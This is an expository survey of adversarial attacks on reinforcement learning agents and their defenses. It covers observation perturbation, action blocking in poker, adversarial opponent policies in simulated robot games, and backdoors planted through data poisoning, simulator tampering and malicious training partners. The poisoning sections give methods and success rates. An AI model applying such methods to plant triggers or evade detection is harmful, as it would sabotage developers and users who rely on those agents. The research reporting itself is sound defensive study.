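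An attacker can use reinforcement learning to find alterations that reduce the victim's total reward. It trains against a victim whose policy stays fixed. The attacker's actions are the alterations, and its reward is the negative of the victim's. In one such attack, SA-RL, the trained attacker outputs the altered observation directly, which is hard to learn when observations contain many numbers. In PA-AD, the attacker instead learns which action by the victim would most reduce the victim's total reward, and a gradient calculation then finds an alteration that leads the victim to take that action.

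The best possible attacker of this kind is at least as harmful as any one-step rule, since it could adopt that rule, but a trained attacker only approximates the best one. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, compared SA-RL and PA-AD with Robust SARSA, which trains a network to predict the victim's long-term reward for each action but doesn't train an attacking policy. Robust SARSA did the most damage in 10 of 18 comparisons. Looking ahead matters, but no single way of doing it was always the strongest.

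### What robust training achieves in 2026

Researchers soon tried to train agents that could withstand such attacks. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) explored retraining a Pong agent on altered screens. Several more elaborate methods now exist:

- SA-Reg penalizes the policy if a small change in the observation changes its actions.
- Radial assumes during training that an attacker makes good actions as unlikely, and bad ones as likely, as the limit ε allows.
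- WocaR-RL trains an extra network to predict the agent's reward under attack.
- SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA train the agent and an attacker in turn.
- Advis, the method that Andam and colleagues propose, estimates the reward under attack by reweighting episodes that the agent has already played.

The table combines their results with those of a second paper, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), which tested combinations of these methods and introduced variants, called RaC, that adjust the weight on robustness during training. The agents control three simulated robots: the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the one-legged Hopper. Each cell gives the return (total reward per episode) under normal conditions, followed by the return under the most damaging attack.

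| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |
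| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

On HalfCheetah, the problem looks close to solved for attacks of this size, since RaC-SA lost only 4% of its return. Hopper is much harder. Advis did best there under attack but still lost 40% of its return, and its return without an attack was 27% below SA-Reg's.

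Making an agent robust usually lowers its normal return, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the method. These results include no undefended agent, so the loss has to be judged by comparing methods. On Walker2d, WocaR-RL had the highest normal return and the lowest return under attack. Adding SA-Reg cut the normal return by 25%, but the agent then lost only 7% under attack. RaC-Radial gave up less normal performance and kept slightly more under attack.

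The exact ranking is uncertain because each method had only three training runs and the results varied widely. RaC-Radial's score of 4,644 on Walker2d, for example, had a standard deviation of 1,333. Andam and colleagues also chose which version of each method to report partly by how it performed against the same attackers used for the final scores, so all the methods would probably do somewhat worse against new attackers.

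Each agent faced 2,328 attackers in testing, compared with 30 to 216 in earlier work. The number matters because an attacker's strength depends on its training settings, and the settings that worked best against one defense often failed against another. A defense can therefore look strong only because nobody tuned an attacker to it. Training one of these agents takes two to three hours, but testing it against all the attackers takes about 1,400 hours of processor time.

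The strength of the attacks used in training also matters. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent trained against attacks of one fixed size resisted that size but did much worse against smaller or larger ones. They use the analogy of a narrow bridge, where an attack that hides the agent's position makes the task impossible and the agent learns nothing useful from failing, though the same attack may be harmless in an open field. Their method weakens the attack in such places so that the agent can always earn a set share of the achievable reward. On HalfCheetah, the only task they report, a share of 60% gave better results than fixed or random attack sizes, both under attack and in normal conditions.

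### Filtering the observations

A less demanding defense is to filter the observation before it reaches the agent. In *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), an attack cut one agent's performance at landing a simulated spacecraft to 59% of normal. Averaging each observation with the two before it raised this to 75%. In a driving simulator, however, attacks had almost no effect on one agent, but the same averaging cut its score to about 54% of normal, and a detector meant to replace suspicious observations cut it to about 16%.

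Another driving agent kept exactly 100% of its normal score under every combination of attack and filter. This may mean that it hardly used its observations, in which case its score is weak evidence of robustness.

Zhang and colleagues found that image compression and median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood, restored part of the lost performance. Much of this benefit disappeared when the attacker accounted for the filter when calculating the alteration.

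### Removing actions from poker agents

An attacker can also restrict an agent's actions without altering its observations. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, May 2026) tested this on agents that learned simplified poker through self-play. In Leduc poker, each player holds one private card, a shared card appears later, and there are two rounds of betting. The standard game has six cards, and Kujur built larger versions with 10, 20 and 40.

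The size of each game is measured in information states, each of which is everything a player knows when making a decision, such as the cards in view and the bets so far. Kujur's adversary was a neural network that could block one action in each of the victim's information states, always leaving at least one available. It learned by trial and error to make the victim lose as much as possible. The victim trained normally for at least 20,000 hands and then for at least 10,000 more while the adversary blocked its actions.

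The table gives the victim's average result per hand.

| Game | Information states | Nothing blocked | Random blocking | Learned blocking | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 6 cards | about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.2 |
| Leduc, 10 cards | 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 4.6 |
| Leduc, 20 cards | 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 4.7 |
| Leduc, 40 cards | 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 4.8 |

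Kujur presents weak evidence that larger games are more vulnerable. The adversary's advantage over random blocking grew from 2.2 to 4.8 times, but nearly all of the increase came between the two smallest games, mostly because random blocking became less harmful. The ratio also includes what the victim lost with nothing blocked. Without those losses, it doesn't rise steadily with game size, going from 2.3 in the smallest game to 5.8, 6.0 and then 5.4 in the largest.

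The evidence for the adversary's advantage over random blocking is more convincing. In six-card Leduc, Kujur used a simpler learning agent and compared the adversary with random blocking in the same number of information states. The victim lost 2.32 per hand to the adversary and 1.03 to random blocking, so the choice of what to block accounted for the larger loss. An adversary that couldn't see the victim's private card still caused a loss of 1.71.

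More training did not help the victim. When the adversary blocked actions only during testing, a normally trained agent lost 0.58 per hand in six-card Leduc. After it continued training with the blocks in place, it lost 2.65 per hand, and an agent trained from scratch that way lost 2.71. In the ten-card game, another type of agent showed no recovery after 15,000 more hands.

There may have been little the victim could do, though Kujur describes this as a failure to adapt. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with three cards and two actions, blocking one action leaves the victim no choice. The adversary could force it to call a bet with a jack, the lowest card, and to fold a king, the highest, and no amount of training can prevent that. Leduc has three actions, so some choice usually remains, but the results don't show how well a perfect player would have done with the remaining actions. The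 opponent also kept all its actions and went on learning, which could explain why the victim's losses grew.

As a defense, randomly removing actions during the victim's training reduced its loss from 2.45 to 1.82 per hand, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Training it with a set of persistent random blocks did not help. Kujur suggests that a defense should instead protect the few decisions where losing an option does the most harm.

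### Whether such an attacker has easier options

An attacker who can rewrite everything an agent sees could simply show it a blank screen, and one who can block its actions could probably switch it off. Wang and colleagues raised a similar objection to attacks that force moves on a Go program. The objection seriously weakens much of this research as an account of real threats.

Attackers usually prefer small changes because they are harder to detect. An operator would notice a blank screen at once, but an agent that plays slightly altered frames badly might just look unreliable. Lin and colleagues attacked rarely for this reason. But stealth only matters to someone who already has access to the input, and the smallest changes have to be made directly to the numbers the network receives. Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 steps, about 0.004 apart, so rounding erases Huang and colleagues'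 changes of 0.001. An attacker would have to insert them after the camera had produced its image, just before the numbers reached the network. Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road might mislead a self-driving car without such access, but they did not test this.

Sensors and equipment also fail by accident, which is another argument for the research, but worst-case results overstate this danger because accidental errors rarely combine in the most harmful way. Worst-case results also overstate the danger of losing actions by accident. Kujur gives broken motors and withdrawn software functions as natural examples, but these remove the same action everywhere. In a small chase game on a grid, permanently removing the "up" action left the victim's score almost unchanged, at 0.71 compared with 0.70, because the victim found another route. An adversary that chose which action to block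 at each position lowered the score to −0.58.

The results are more useful as a stress test. If an agent keeps most of its return against the worst alteration that thousands of attackers can find, ordinary sensor noise of the same size is unlikely to cause much trouble. An agent that fails the test may still be reliable where nobody can tamper with its inputs, although it may also be vulnerable to attackers without special access, such as an opponent who can only make legal moves.

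## Simulated humanoids beaten by opponents that fall over

Gleave and colleagues were the first to demonstrate adversarial policies, in a paper posted in 2019 and presented at a conference in 2020. Their attacker controls only the victim's opponent in a game and can influence what the victim observes only by moving that opponent's body. It has no access to the victim's inputs or controls, which it would need to alter observations directly or block actions.

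### Four games between simulated robots

The games take place in MuJoCo, a physics simulator:

- Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. The kicker wins by getting the ball between the goalposts. Otherwise the goalie wins, provided it stays close to the goal.
- In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line. The blocker wins if the runner doesn't get there.
- In Sumo Humans, two humanoid robots meet in a round arena, and a player wins by staying upright after the other has fallen.
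- Sumo Ants has the same rules, but the robots are "ants" with four legs.

Each robot observed the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, as well as the position of its opponent's joints. The victims were the kicker, the runner and the wrestlers.

Trapit Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI had trained these victims by self-play for between 680 million and 1,360 million steps, pitting each against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Gleave said that attacking another team's agents seemed fairer, because nobody could then blame the results on the attackers having trained the victims badly.

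Because these are two-player zero-sum games, an adversary that beats the victim more often than the victim's usual opponent does proves that the victim and that opponent were not in equilibrium. A successful attack in a cooperative task such as driving wouldn't prove that the victim had a flaw, since even the best possible policy may suffer if another driver is determined to cause a crash.

### Reducing two players to one

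A short formula shows how a frozen victim becomes part of the adversary's environment. Let T(s′ | s, a, v) be the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action v. The frozen victim chooses v with probability π(v | s), which never changes. Averaging over the victim's actions gives the adversary's own rule for what happens next:

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(v | s) · T(s′ | s, a, v)

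The sum covers every action the victim might take. Suppose that in some state the runner steps left 70% of the time and right 30%. If the adversary raises a leg, the runner falls 20% of the time after stepping left and 60% after stepping right. Raising a leg therefore makes the runner fall with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. The adversary can estimate this probability from repeated games without knowing the separate probabilities, just as it could learn that a slippery floor causes falls.

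The same averaging works for the adversary's rewards. If the victim kept learning, the 70% and 30% would change and the adversary's earlier experience would go out of date.

Gleave and colleagues trained the adversary with PPO, one of the training methods in the Atari experiments. The adversary started from a random network and received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. Training lasted 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victims' training, and took about eight hours on four processor cores.

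### Why 20 million steps were enough

The adversary only had to find one weakness in a fixed policy, whereas the victim had to learn to cope with many versions of an improving opponent. Gleave told Filan that self-play usually changes both players too often for either to get close to a best response. Training against a fixed victim for 10 or 20 million steps gets reasonably close. The researchers settled on 20 million because further training brought diminishing returns.

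Training the adversary from scratch also seems to have helped. The same training didn't improve one of the victim's normal opponents, which already won many of its games. That opponent and the victim had apparently reached a local equilibrium, where small changes of strategy don't help but a very different strategy can.

Gleave had not expected a random network to succeed, since it would have to beat a capable victim before it received any positive reward. His coauthor Michael Dennis kept trying anyway. The rules probably helped, because a goalie or blocker wins whenever the victim fails. Gleave thought an adversarial kicker would be harder to train, since it would have to make the goalie fail and then still score.

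### Winning from the ground

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up or touches the runner, but the runner often falls over anyway. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalie also lies on the ground and doesn't try to block the ball. It won 93% of games against one kicker, while a normal goalie won 80%.

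In Sumo Humans, a player that falls over loses immediately, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. One of the three victims fell in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary's win rates were 62% and 45%, lower than those of normal opponents. The adversary in Sumo Ants did poorly.

These figures come from the best of five training runs against each victim. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the attack on the runner from eight random starting points and found an average win rate only slightly above 50%. The 86% figure is a fair measure of what an attacker can achieve by training several adversaries and keeping the best, but a single attempt will do worse on average.

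### A runner that can't see its opponent

The adversary won through what the runner saw, not by physically obstructing it. Gleave and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the runner's observation that describes the opponent with a fixed value, typical of the start of a game. The adversary's body was still on the track, but the runner could no longer see what it was doing. This "masked" runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, while the normal runner won 14%.

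Masking did hurt the runner against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. No version of the runner was best against every opponent, so the results are non-transitive. They also show that more information can make an agent perform worse. An ideal reasoner can never expect to do worse by learning more, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. The runner, however, had learned to react to its opponent's body and kept reacting even when this made it fall.

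Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, repeated the test on all four games, setting the hidden values to zero and counting draws as successes for the victim. Against their rerun of the original attack, hiding the values raised the runner's success rate from 48% to 97% and the kicker's from 45% to 97%, but the victim's rate in Sumo Humans rose only from 65% to 68%. The explanation is therefore convincing for the two games in which the adversary lies down, but not for sumo, where the adversary kneels and may simply be hard to knock over.

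The adversary hardly needs to see the victim. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, also reran the original attack and then hid the victim from its opponent. In You Shall Not Pass, this cut a normal blocker's win rate from 38% to 1%, but the adversary's only from 56% to 48%. A normal blocker has to respond to the runner, while the adversary seems mostly to perform a fixed routine that upsets the runner whatever the runner does.

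### Strange behavior is not enough

The adversaries don't win simply because a robot writhing on the ground is unlike the opponents the victims trained against. Gleave and colleagues also tested an opponent that moved at random and another that applied no force to its joints. Each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. To a human viewer, the random opponent looks fairly similar to the adversary, but the runner beats it easily.

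An unfamiliar situation therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent fail, even one with a serious weakness. Someone has to search for the unfamiliar behavior that causes a failure. Bansal's team had also pushed one of the victims with random forces during a game, and it generally kept its balance.

Kick and Defend is a partial exception. The random and motionless goalies won between 30% and 50% of games, perhaps because a goalie wins whenever the kicker misses. The adversary won 93%, but it would probably have won some of those games just by lying still.

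### Inside the victim's network

The researchers also recorded 128 activations from each victim's network at each step, for 20,000 steps against each opponent. Activations are the numbers that a network's internal units produce as it chooses an action. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against one normal opponent. The model could then estimate how likely any other set of activations would be in such games.

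The adversaries produced the least likely activations in the victim's network. Normal opponents that weren't used to fit the model mostly produced activations about as likely as those it was fitted to. Random opponents rarely won, but they produced activations almost as unlikely as the adversaries did. In Sumo Humans, even some normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as those from random ones. Unusual activations may accompany an attack, but they don't explain why the victim fails. An alarm based on them would also go off for many harmless opponents.

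Gleave offered Filan a guess at the mechanism. A kicker might learn that the direction a goalie faces predicts which way it will dive, and adjust its step to match. An adversary that twists its body far beyond the normal range could then provoke such a large adjustment that the kicker loses its balance. Gleave added that nobody understood the failure well. The activation data don't test his guess.

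### Humanoids and ants

If the adversary works through the victim's observations, it should do better when it controls more of them. Research on image classifiers had suggested that inputs with more dimensions are easier to attack. Gleave and colleagues compared the two sumo games, in which the opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers for a humanoid and 15 for an ant. As they had predicted, the adversary won far less often in the ant game.

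The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the bodies also differ in other ways. Gleave acknowledged to Filan that ants are more stable, with four legs and a low center of mass, while a humanoid has to balance constantly. Filan suggested having an ant wrestle a humanoid to separate the effect of the adversary's body from that of the victim's, but Bansal's team had not released agents trained for that match.

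The difference in the number of inputs also looks too small to explain the result. Under the square-root rule for weighted sums, going from 15 to 24 inputs increases an optimized change's advantage over a random one by only about 26%. Real networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but stability is at least as plausible an explanation. The masking results also suggest that the adversary's success in Sumo Humans depends little on what the victim sees.

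### Retraining the runner

The obvious defense is to train the victim against the adversary that beats it. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner for another 20 million steps, and the adversary's win rate fell from 86% to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary could no longer deal with a normal blocker. Mixing in games against the normal blocker mostly prevented this, although the blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before the retraining.

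They then froze a retrained runner and repeated the attack. The new adversary won 88% of games against this runner and 76% against the original runner, which it had never faced in training. It won by lying on the track and tripping the runner, whereas the earlier adversary had made the runner fall from a distance.

Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, takes this as a sign that the retrained runner was meaningfully more robust, since an opponent now had to interfere with it physically. That may be true of this one weakness, but a newly trained opponent could beat the runner at least as often as before. The original adversary's 10% win rate was a misleading measure of security because the runner had trained specifically to beat that adversary.

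### Stronger attacks on the same robots

The original method trained the adversary with PPO and rewarded it only for the result of the game. Wu and colleagues added a reward for changing the victim's actions, and adjusted it according to how much attention the victim seemed to pay to the adversary, which they estimated from an approximate copy of the victim's network. Their adversary beat the runner in about 60% of games on average. It reached 50% after 11 million training steps, compared with 20 million for the original method. However, the attacker needs to know what the victim observes.

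Guo and colleagues trained the adversary to maximize its own expected reward minus the victim's. In a strictly zero-sum game, this is equivalent to maximizing its own reward alone. But developers often give both players the same reward for a draw or add rewards for progress during the game, so an adversary can earn a high reward without hurting the victim much. In StarCraft II, a strategy game with many such rewards, the new method won 98% of games, compared with 31% for the original.

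While the adversary was learning, Bui and colleagues trained another network to imitate the victim and gave the adversary that network's prediction of the victim's next action at every step. They compared all three kinds of opponent with a normal one over 1,000 games each. The table gives the share of games the opponent won, with the share it won or drew in parentheses.

| Game | Normal opponent | Original attack | Guo and colleagues | Bui and colleagues |
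|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% (29%) | 48% (49%) | 80% (80%) | 89% (90%) |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% (38%) | 56% (56%) | 68% (68%) | 67% (67%) |
| Sumo Humans | 7% (7%) | 22% (61%) | 36% (77%) | 72% (87%) |
| Sumo Ants | 39% (56%) | 10% (41%) | 2% (81%) | 3% (80%) |

The normal opponents did worse here than in the original paper, so it is best to compare figures only within the table. The kicker and the humanoid wrestler were much more exploitable than they had appeared under the first attack.

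In Sumo Ants, the newer attacks led to draws instead of wins. Guo and colleagues found that their adversary learned to jump out of the arena before touching its opponent, which the rules count as a draw. Hiding the adversary from the victim made almost no difference. The flaw was in the game's rules, so a better-trained victim might not have been able to do much about it.

Other researchers relaxed the assumption that the attacker fully controls one opponent and sees everything. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) attacked teams of agents when the attacker could see only some of them. They trained a separate policy for each number of visible victims and switched between them during play. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the approach to agents on neither side.

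Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, considered an attacker with only partial control of an agent. At each step, the attacker's policy acts with probability ε and the agent's normal policy acts otherwise. A small ε keeps the agent's behavior close to normal, which makes the attack harder to notice than one in which the robot lies on the floor. In simulated robot sumo, their attacks were much less conspicuous than earlier ones with the same win rate.

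They also proved that such an attack can't reduce the victim's expected total reward by more than 2ε/(1 − γ)², where each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. This limit is weak in long games. With γ = 0.99, it is 20,000ε, but the victim's total reward can never exceed 100, so the limit is only meaningful when the attacker controls fewer than one step in 200.

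### Later defenses

Retraining works better when the adversary used for it is stronger. Guo and colleagues retrained one kicker against their own adversary and another against the original, weaker kind. The first kicker won or drew 68% of games against the stronger adversary and 66% against the weaker one, while the second won or drew 35% and 73%. They also mixed normal games into the retraining, and the victims kept their ordinary skills. Wu and colleagues retrained their victims only on games against the adversary, and these victims then lost to ordinary opponents.

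These scores come from adversaries trained against the old victims. As the runner's case showed, a victim can beat every known adversary and still lose to a new one. Ma and colleagues also found that retraining was not enough in team games. Switching among several victim policies, or continuing to update them, reduced the damage only moderately.

Liu and colleagues tried to keep the victim from overfitting to one attacker by training the two together, with the attacker learning much faster, so that the victim always practices against something close to the worst current attack. They proved that an idealized version of this method converges to the most robust policy. In a small poker game and robot sumo, the method produced agents that were less exploitable than those trained by ordinary self-play. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes another defense for two-player games, also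 with a mathematical guarantee.

### How good the victims were

The victims that Gleave and colleagues called state of the art were only the best available agents for these particular games. Gleave told Filan that the robots were decent kickers but "not about to win the World Cup". Walking and balancing are hard for a simulated humanoid, and an agent that can barely keep its footing may be unusually easy to topple. All the original victims came from one set of games and one training method, and an adversary could directly change their observations just by moving a limb.

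The experiments therefore did not show whether stronger agents had similar weaknesses. Gleave suspected that any agent relying only on a neural network would have them. He expected programs that search ahead, as the best Go programs do, to be much harder to beat, because an attacker would have to fool them even after they had examined the consequences of a bad move.

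## The same games with a planted trigger: how data poisoning differs

A simulated runner that collapses when its opponent behaves oddly may have a gap in its training, as did the runner that Gleave and colleagues attacked. But an attacker may instead have trained it to collapse in response to a chosen trigger. Such a hidden response is called a backdoor, and attackers usually plant it by data poisoning.

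### A runner trained to fail

In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in agents for simulated robot games, including You Shall Not Pass and humanoid sumo. They assume the attacker is a developer who trains an agent for a customer or offers a finished one for download. The customer can examine the program's structure but can't recognize a backdoor in the network's weights.

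The developer first trains an agent to lose as fast as possible. In You Shall Not Pass, this agent lost after 63 steps on average, compared with 72 for an agent that did nothing. The developer then records games in which a normal agent plays to win, and games in which the opponent shows the trigger and the losing agent takes over. A single network is trained to imitate the agents' play in both kinds of game. The network has a memory because it must keep losing after the trigger has disappeared.

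The trigger was the opponent standing still for a short time. Wang, Javed and colleagues chose it because spectators would hardly notice it and normal opponents rarely do it. The table gives the share of games that each agent won. The last column covers poisoned agents after further training on 1,000 normal games.

| Game | Clean agent | Poisoned agent, no trigger | Poisoned agent, trigger | Trigger, after further training |
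|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Run to Goal, ants | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

In You Shall Not Pass, the poisoned runner was as good as a clean one until it saw the trigger, which was the opponent standing still for 30 steps or more. With the trigger, it won none of its 1,000 games. The backdoor worked less well in Run to Goal, where two robots race past each other to opposite finish lines. The triggered humanoid rarely won, but it tied 69% of its games and lost only 21%, whereas it lost 52% when it saw no trigger.

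Gleave and colleagues' unpoisoned runner won 14% of its games against the adversary that lies on the ground, about as poor a result as the poisoned runner's, and the games would look much the same to a spectator. However, the unpoisoned runner almost always beat a motionless opponent, so standing still does not normally make a runner fall. The comparison is loose because the two runners differ in design and training, but it suggests that the trigger worked only because the developer had trained the runner to respond to it.

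To make the unpoisoned runner fail, the attackers had to search for a situation that its training had left out. The poisoned runner's attacker didn't need to search, because the training had deliberately included the situation that made it fail and the attacker knew it from the start.

### Searching for triggers from outside

A buyer who can only play against an agent will have trouble telling a planted weakness from an accidental one. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) detects backdoors by searching for sequences of opponent moves that make the agent do badly. It found triggers in over 99% of attempts in games between humanoids. But it counts any sequence that leads to a low score as a trigger, so it would presumably also flag an honestly trained agent with a serious weakness.

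This ambiguity matters less for protecting the agent than for a buyer who wants to know whether the developer cheated. When an opponent begins a known harmful sequence, Chen and colleagues' method plans a few steps ahead in a simulator and replaces the agent's action with a safer one. This raised the win rate of poisoned humanoids from 35% to 53%. It might also work against weaknesses that nobody planted.

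*PolicyCleanse* (2022), an earlier method that also searches for harmful opponent moves, separated all poisoned agents from clean ones in its tests. This may mean planted triggers are easier to find than natural weaknesses. A longer search might have found weaknesses in the clean agents too.

### Poisoning without a fixed data set

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience instead of acting for itself, and *BAFFLE* (2022) shows that an attacker can hide backdoors in the recordings. A self-trained agent has no such recordings, but its experience still passes through software, where an attacker can interfere at several points.

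The most direct approach is to change the observations and rewards while the agent trains. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (*TrojDRL*, 2019) did this with Atari agents, using a small patch in the corner of the screen as the trigger. They altered 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. The agents played normally without the patch, but when it appeared, they took the attacker's chosen action 99% to 100% of the time. In Breakout, poisoned agents lost a life after 20 to 26 consecutive frames with the patch, while a clean agent lasted 723 frames.

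The attack in *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) needed even fewer changes. The attacker waits until an episode ends, then alters some of its observations and rewards before the agent learns from them. The trigger worked every time in six tasks, including simulated driving and bitcoin trading, and the agents kept at least 96.5% of their normal return. In the trading task, the attacker altered as little as 0.0006% of the training data.

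Both attacks require access to the computer on which the agent trains. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, removed this requirement by tampering only with the simulator. Their attack, Daze, works without reading or changing the rewards. The agent earns less total reward in the altered simulator when it ignores the trigger, so an agent that pursues reward learns to obey it.

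With triggers in 1% of steps, three simulated robots obeyed the trigger between 92% and 99% of the time. In four Atari games, the attack succeeded 97.6% to 99.9% of the time with triggers in only 0.3% of steps. The backdoors also transferred to real machines. One wheeled robot normally waited for another to pass at an intersection, but accelerated into it when the trigger was present. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrates printable triggers on a similar robot.

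In both its 2024 and 2026 papers, Rathbun's group proved that, under certain assumptions, the best possible policy for the altered training problem always obeys the trigger and plays optimally the rest of the time. A more capable learner should therefore acquire the backdoor more reliably. In two-player zero-sum games, by contrast, a more capable learner should have fewer unplanted weaknesses, because one that reached an equilibrium strategy would have none.

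An attacker can also avoid the training run. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, tested two such attacks on six Atari games. One hides in a widely shared software component that stores an agent's recent experience during training. Its trigger produced the chosen action more than 96% of the time in three games, but only 23% to 31% in the other three. The other attack edits the weights of a finished network and needs no training data. It succeeded at least 99% of the time in every game and got past two leading defenses.

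Editing finished weights is data poisoning only in a loose sense, since the attacker doesn't change the data the agent learned from. The more usual method, training a finished agent further on poisoned experience, is harder. *UNIDOOR* (2025) found that the success rate of a single backdoor was 10.5% lower when the attacker started from a well-trained policy than when training began from scratch. One likely reason is that networks become less able to learn new behavior as they train.

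### Planted and unplanted weaknesses compared

| | Planted backdoor | Weakness left by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | Before the agent is in use, to plant the backdoor, and afterward, to show the trigger | After training |
| Access the attacker needs | Some part of the training process, or the finished weights | The chance to play against the agent or a copy of it, usually many times |
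| Whether retraining from clean data removes it | Yes, if the developer starts again and the software is clean too | No, because the original data was already clean |
| Whether the training record can reveal it | Sometimes, but altered samples may be extremely rare, and later edits to the weights leave no trace there | The record contains no tampering, and missing situations are too numerous to check one by one |
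| Who can exploit it | Anyone who knows the trigger or manages to find it | Anyone who finds a successful attack or copies one |

Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor only if the developer also removes its cause. Vyas and colleagues point out that retraining with the same compromised software will plant the backdoor again. Continuing to train a poisoned agent on normal games takes less computation than starting again, but is much less effective. It raised the triggered runner's win rate only from 17.0% to 23.8%, and 500 more rounds of training made almost no difference. Wang, Javed and colleagues suggest that normal games hardly ever contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't correct the agent's response to it.

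Ordinary self-play fails to repair unplanted weaknesses for much the same reason. Developers can add known attacks to the training, but this may not be enough. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a web page on attacks against the Go program KataGo, reports that KataGo's developer did this and an attacker still won after some further training of its own.

Kiourti and colleagues tested whether a defender could find the altered samples in a training record. They used a method that groups samples by the activity they produce inside the network, assuming that poisoned samples will form their own group. It failed at a poisoning rate of 0.025%. Even when 10% of the samples were poisoned, the method grouped the poisoned samples with clean ones. The poisoned samples did separate when the researchers used three groups instead of two, but a real defender would not have known to do this.

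With Daze, the defender has no clean record for comparison because all the experience comes from the tampered simulator. The tampering also resembles domain randomization, in which developers vary a simulator's physics and add disturbances so that the agent learns to cope with variety. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues recommend using simulators whose code the developer can inspect, though they warn that inspection can miss things.

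### Opponents that play while the agent is learning

If an adversary plays against a victim that is still learning, its moves become part of the victim's training data, and it can plant a backdoor using only legal moves.

In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in two-player Atari games. Their attacker supplies a ready-made training partner, the kind developers often download to save time. The partner can't see or change the learner's rewards, observations or weights. It usually plays to win, but occasionally stands idle for four steps as a trigger. If the learner responds with the moves the attacker wants, the partner starts losing on purpose, so the learner finds that those moves help it win.

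With a trigger probability of 3% during training, the attack's success rate afterward ranged from 31% for one Pong agent to 91% for one Boxing agent. Agents with a memory were more vulnerable. The Boxing agent's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when its opponent showed the trigger 30% of the time. The trigger, which was the opponent idling, did not harm agents trained without the attack. One such Pong agent scored 18.9 against an opponent that never showed the trigger and 19.4 against one that showed it 30% of the time.

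Any opponent who knows the trigger can use it, including one that had no part in the training. Further training against normal opponents reduced the attack's success rate for one agent only from 83.2% to 69.5%. Training the agent against a variety of opponents from the start did not prevent the attack either. A careful developer might still notice that the partner is odd, because it has to keep track of its own score and switch between several behaviors, which a plain neural network can't do.

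Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a more powerful attacker, who can change the rewards and actions passing between several learning agents and their environment. They proved that in some games, changing only the rewards or only the actions can't steer the agents efficiently, even if the attacker knows everything about the game. An attacker who changes both can steer a broad class of learners toward a chosen policy. The total tampering grows more slowly than the length of training, so the average tampering per step shrinks as training gets longer.

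Letting an agent learn after release may therefore help it adapt to attacks that would keep beating a frozen agent, but it also gives opponents a chance to teach it bad habits.

### Games contributed by volunteers

Pure self-play rules out a malicious training partner, but the games may still come from computers the developers don't control. KataGo has relied on volunteers to generate self-play games since November 2020. More than 1,500 accounts have uploaded about 106 million training games, and one account supplied roughly a tenth of them. In one week in 2026, 62 accounts uploaded about 408,000 games, 38% of them from a single account.

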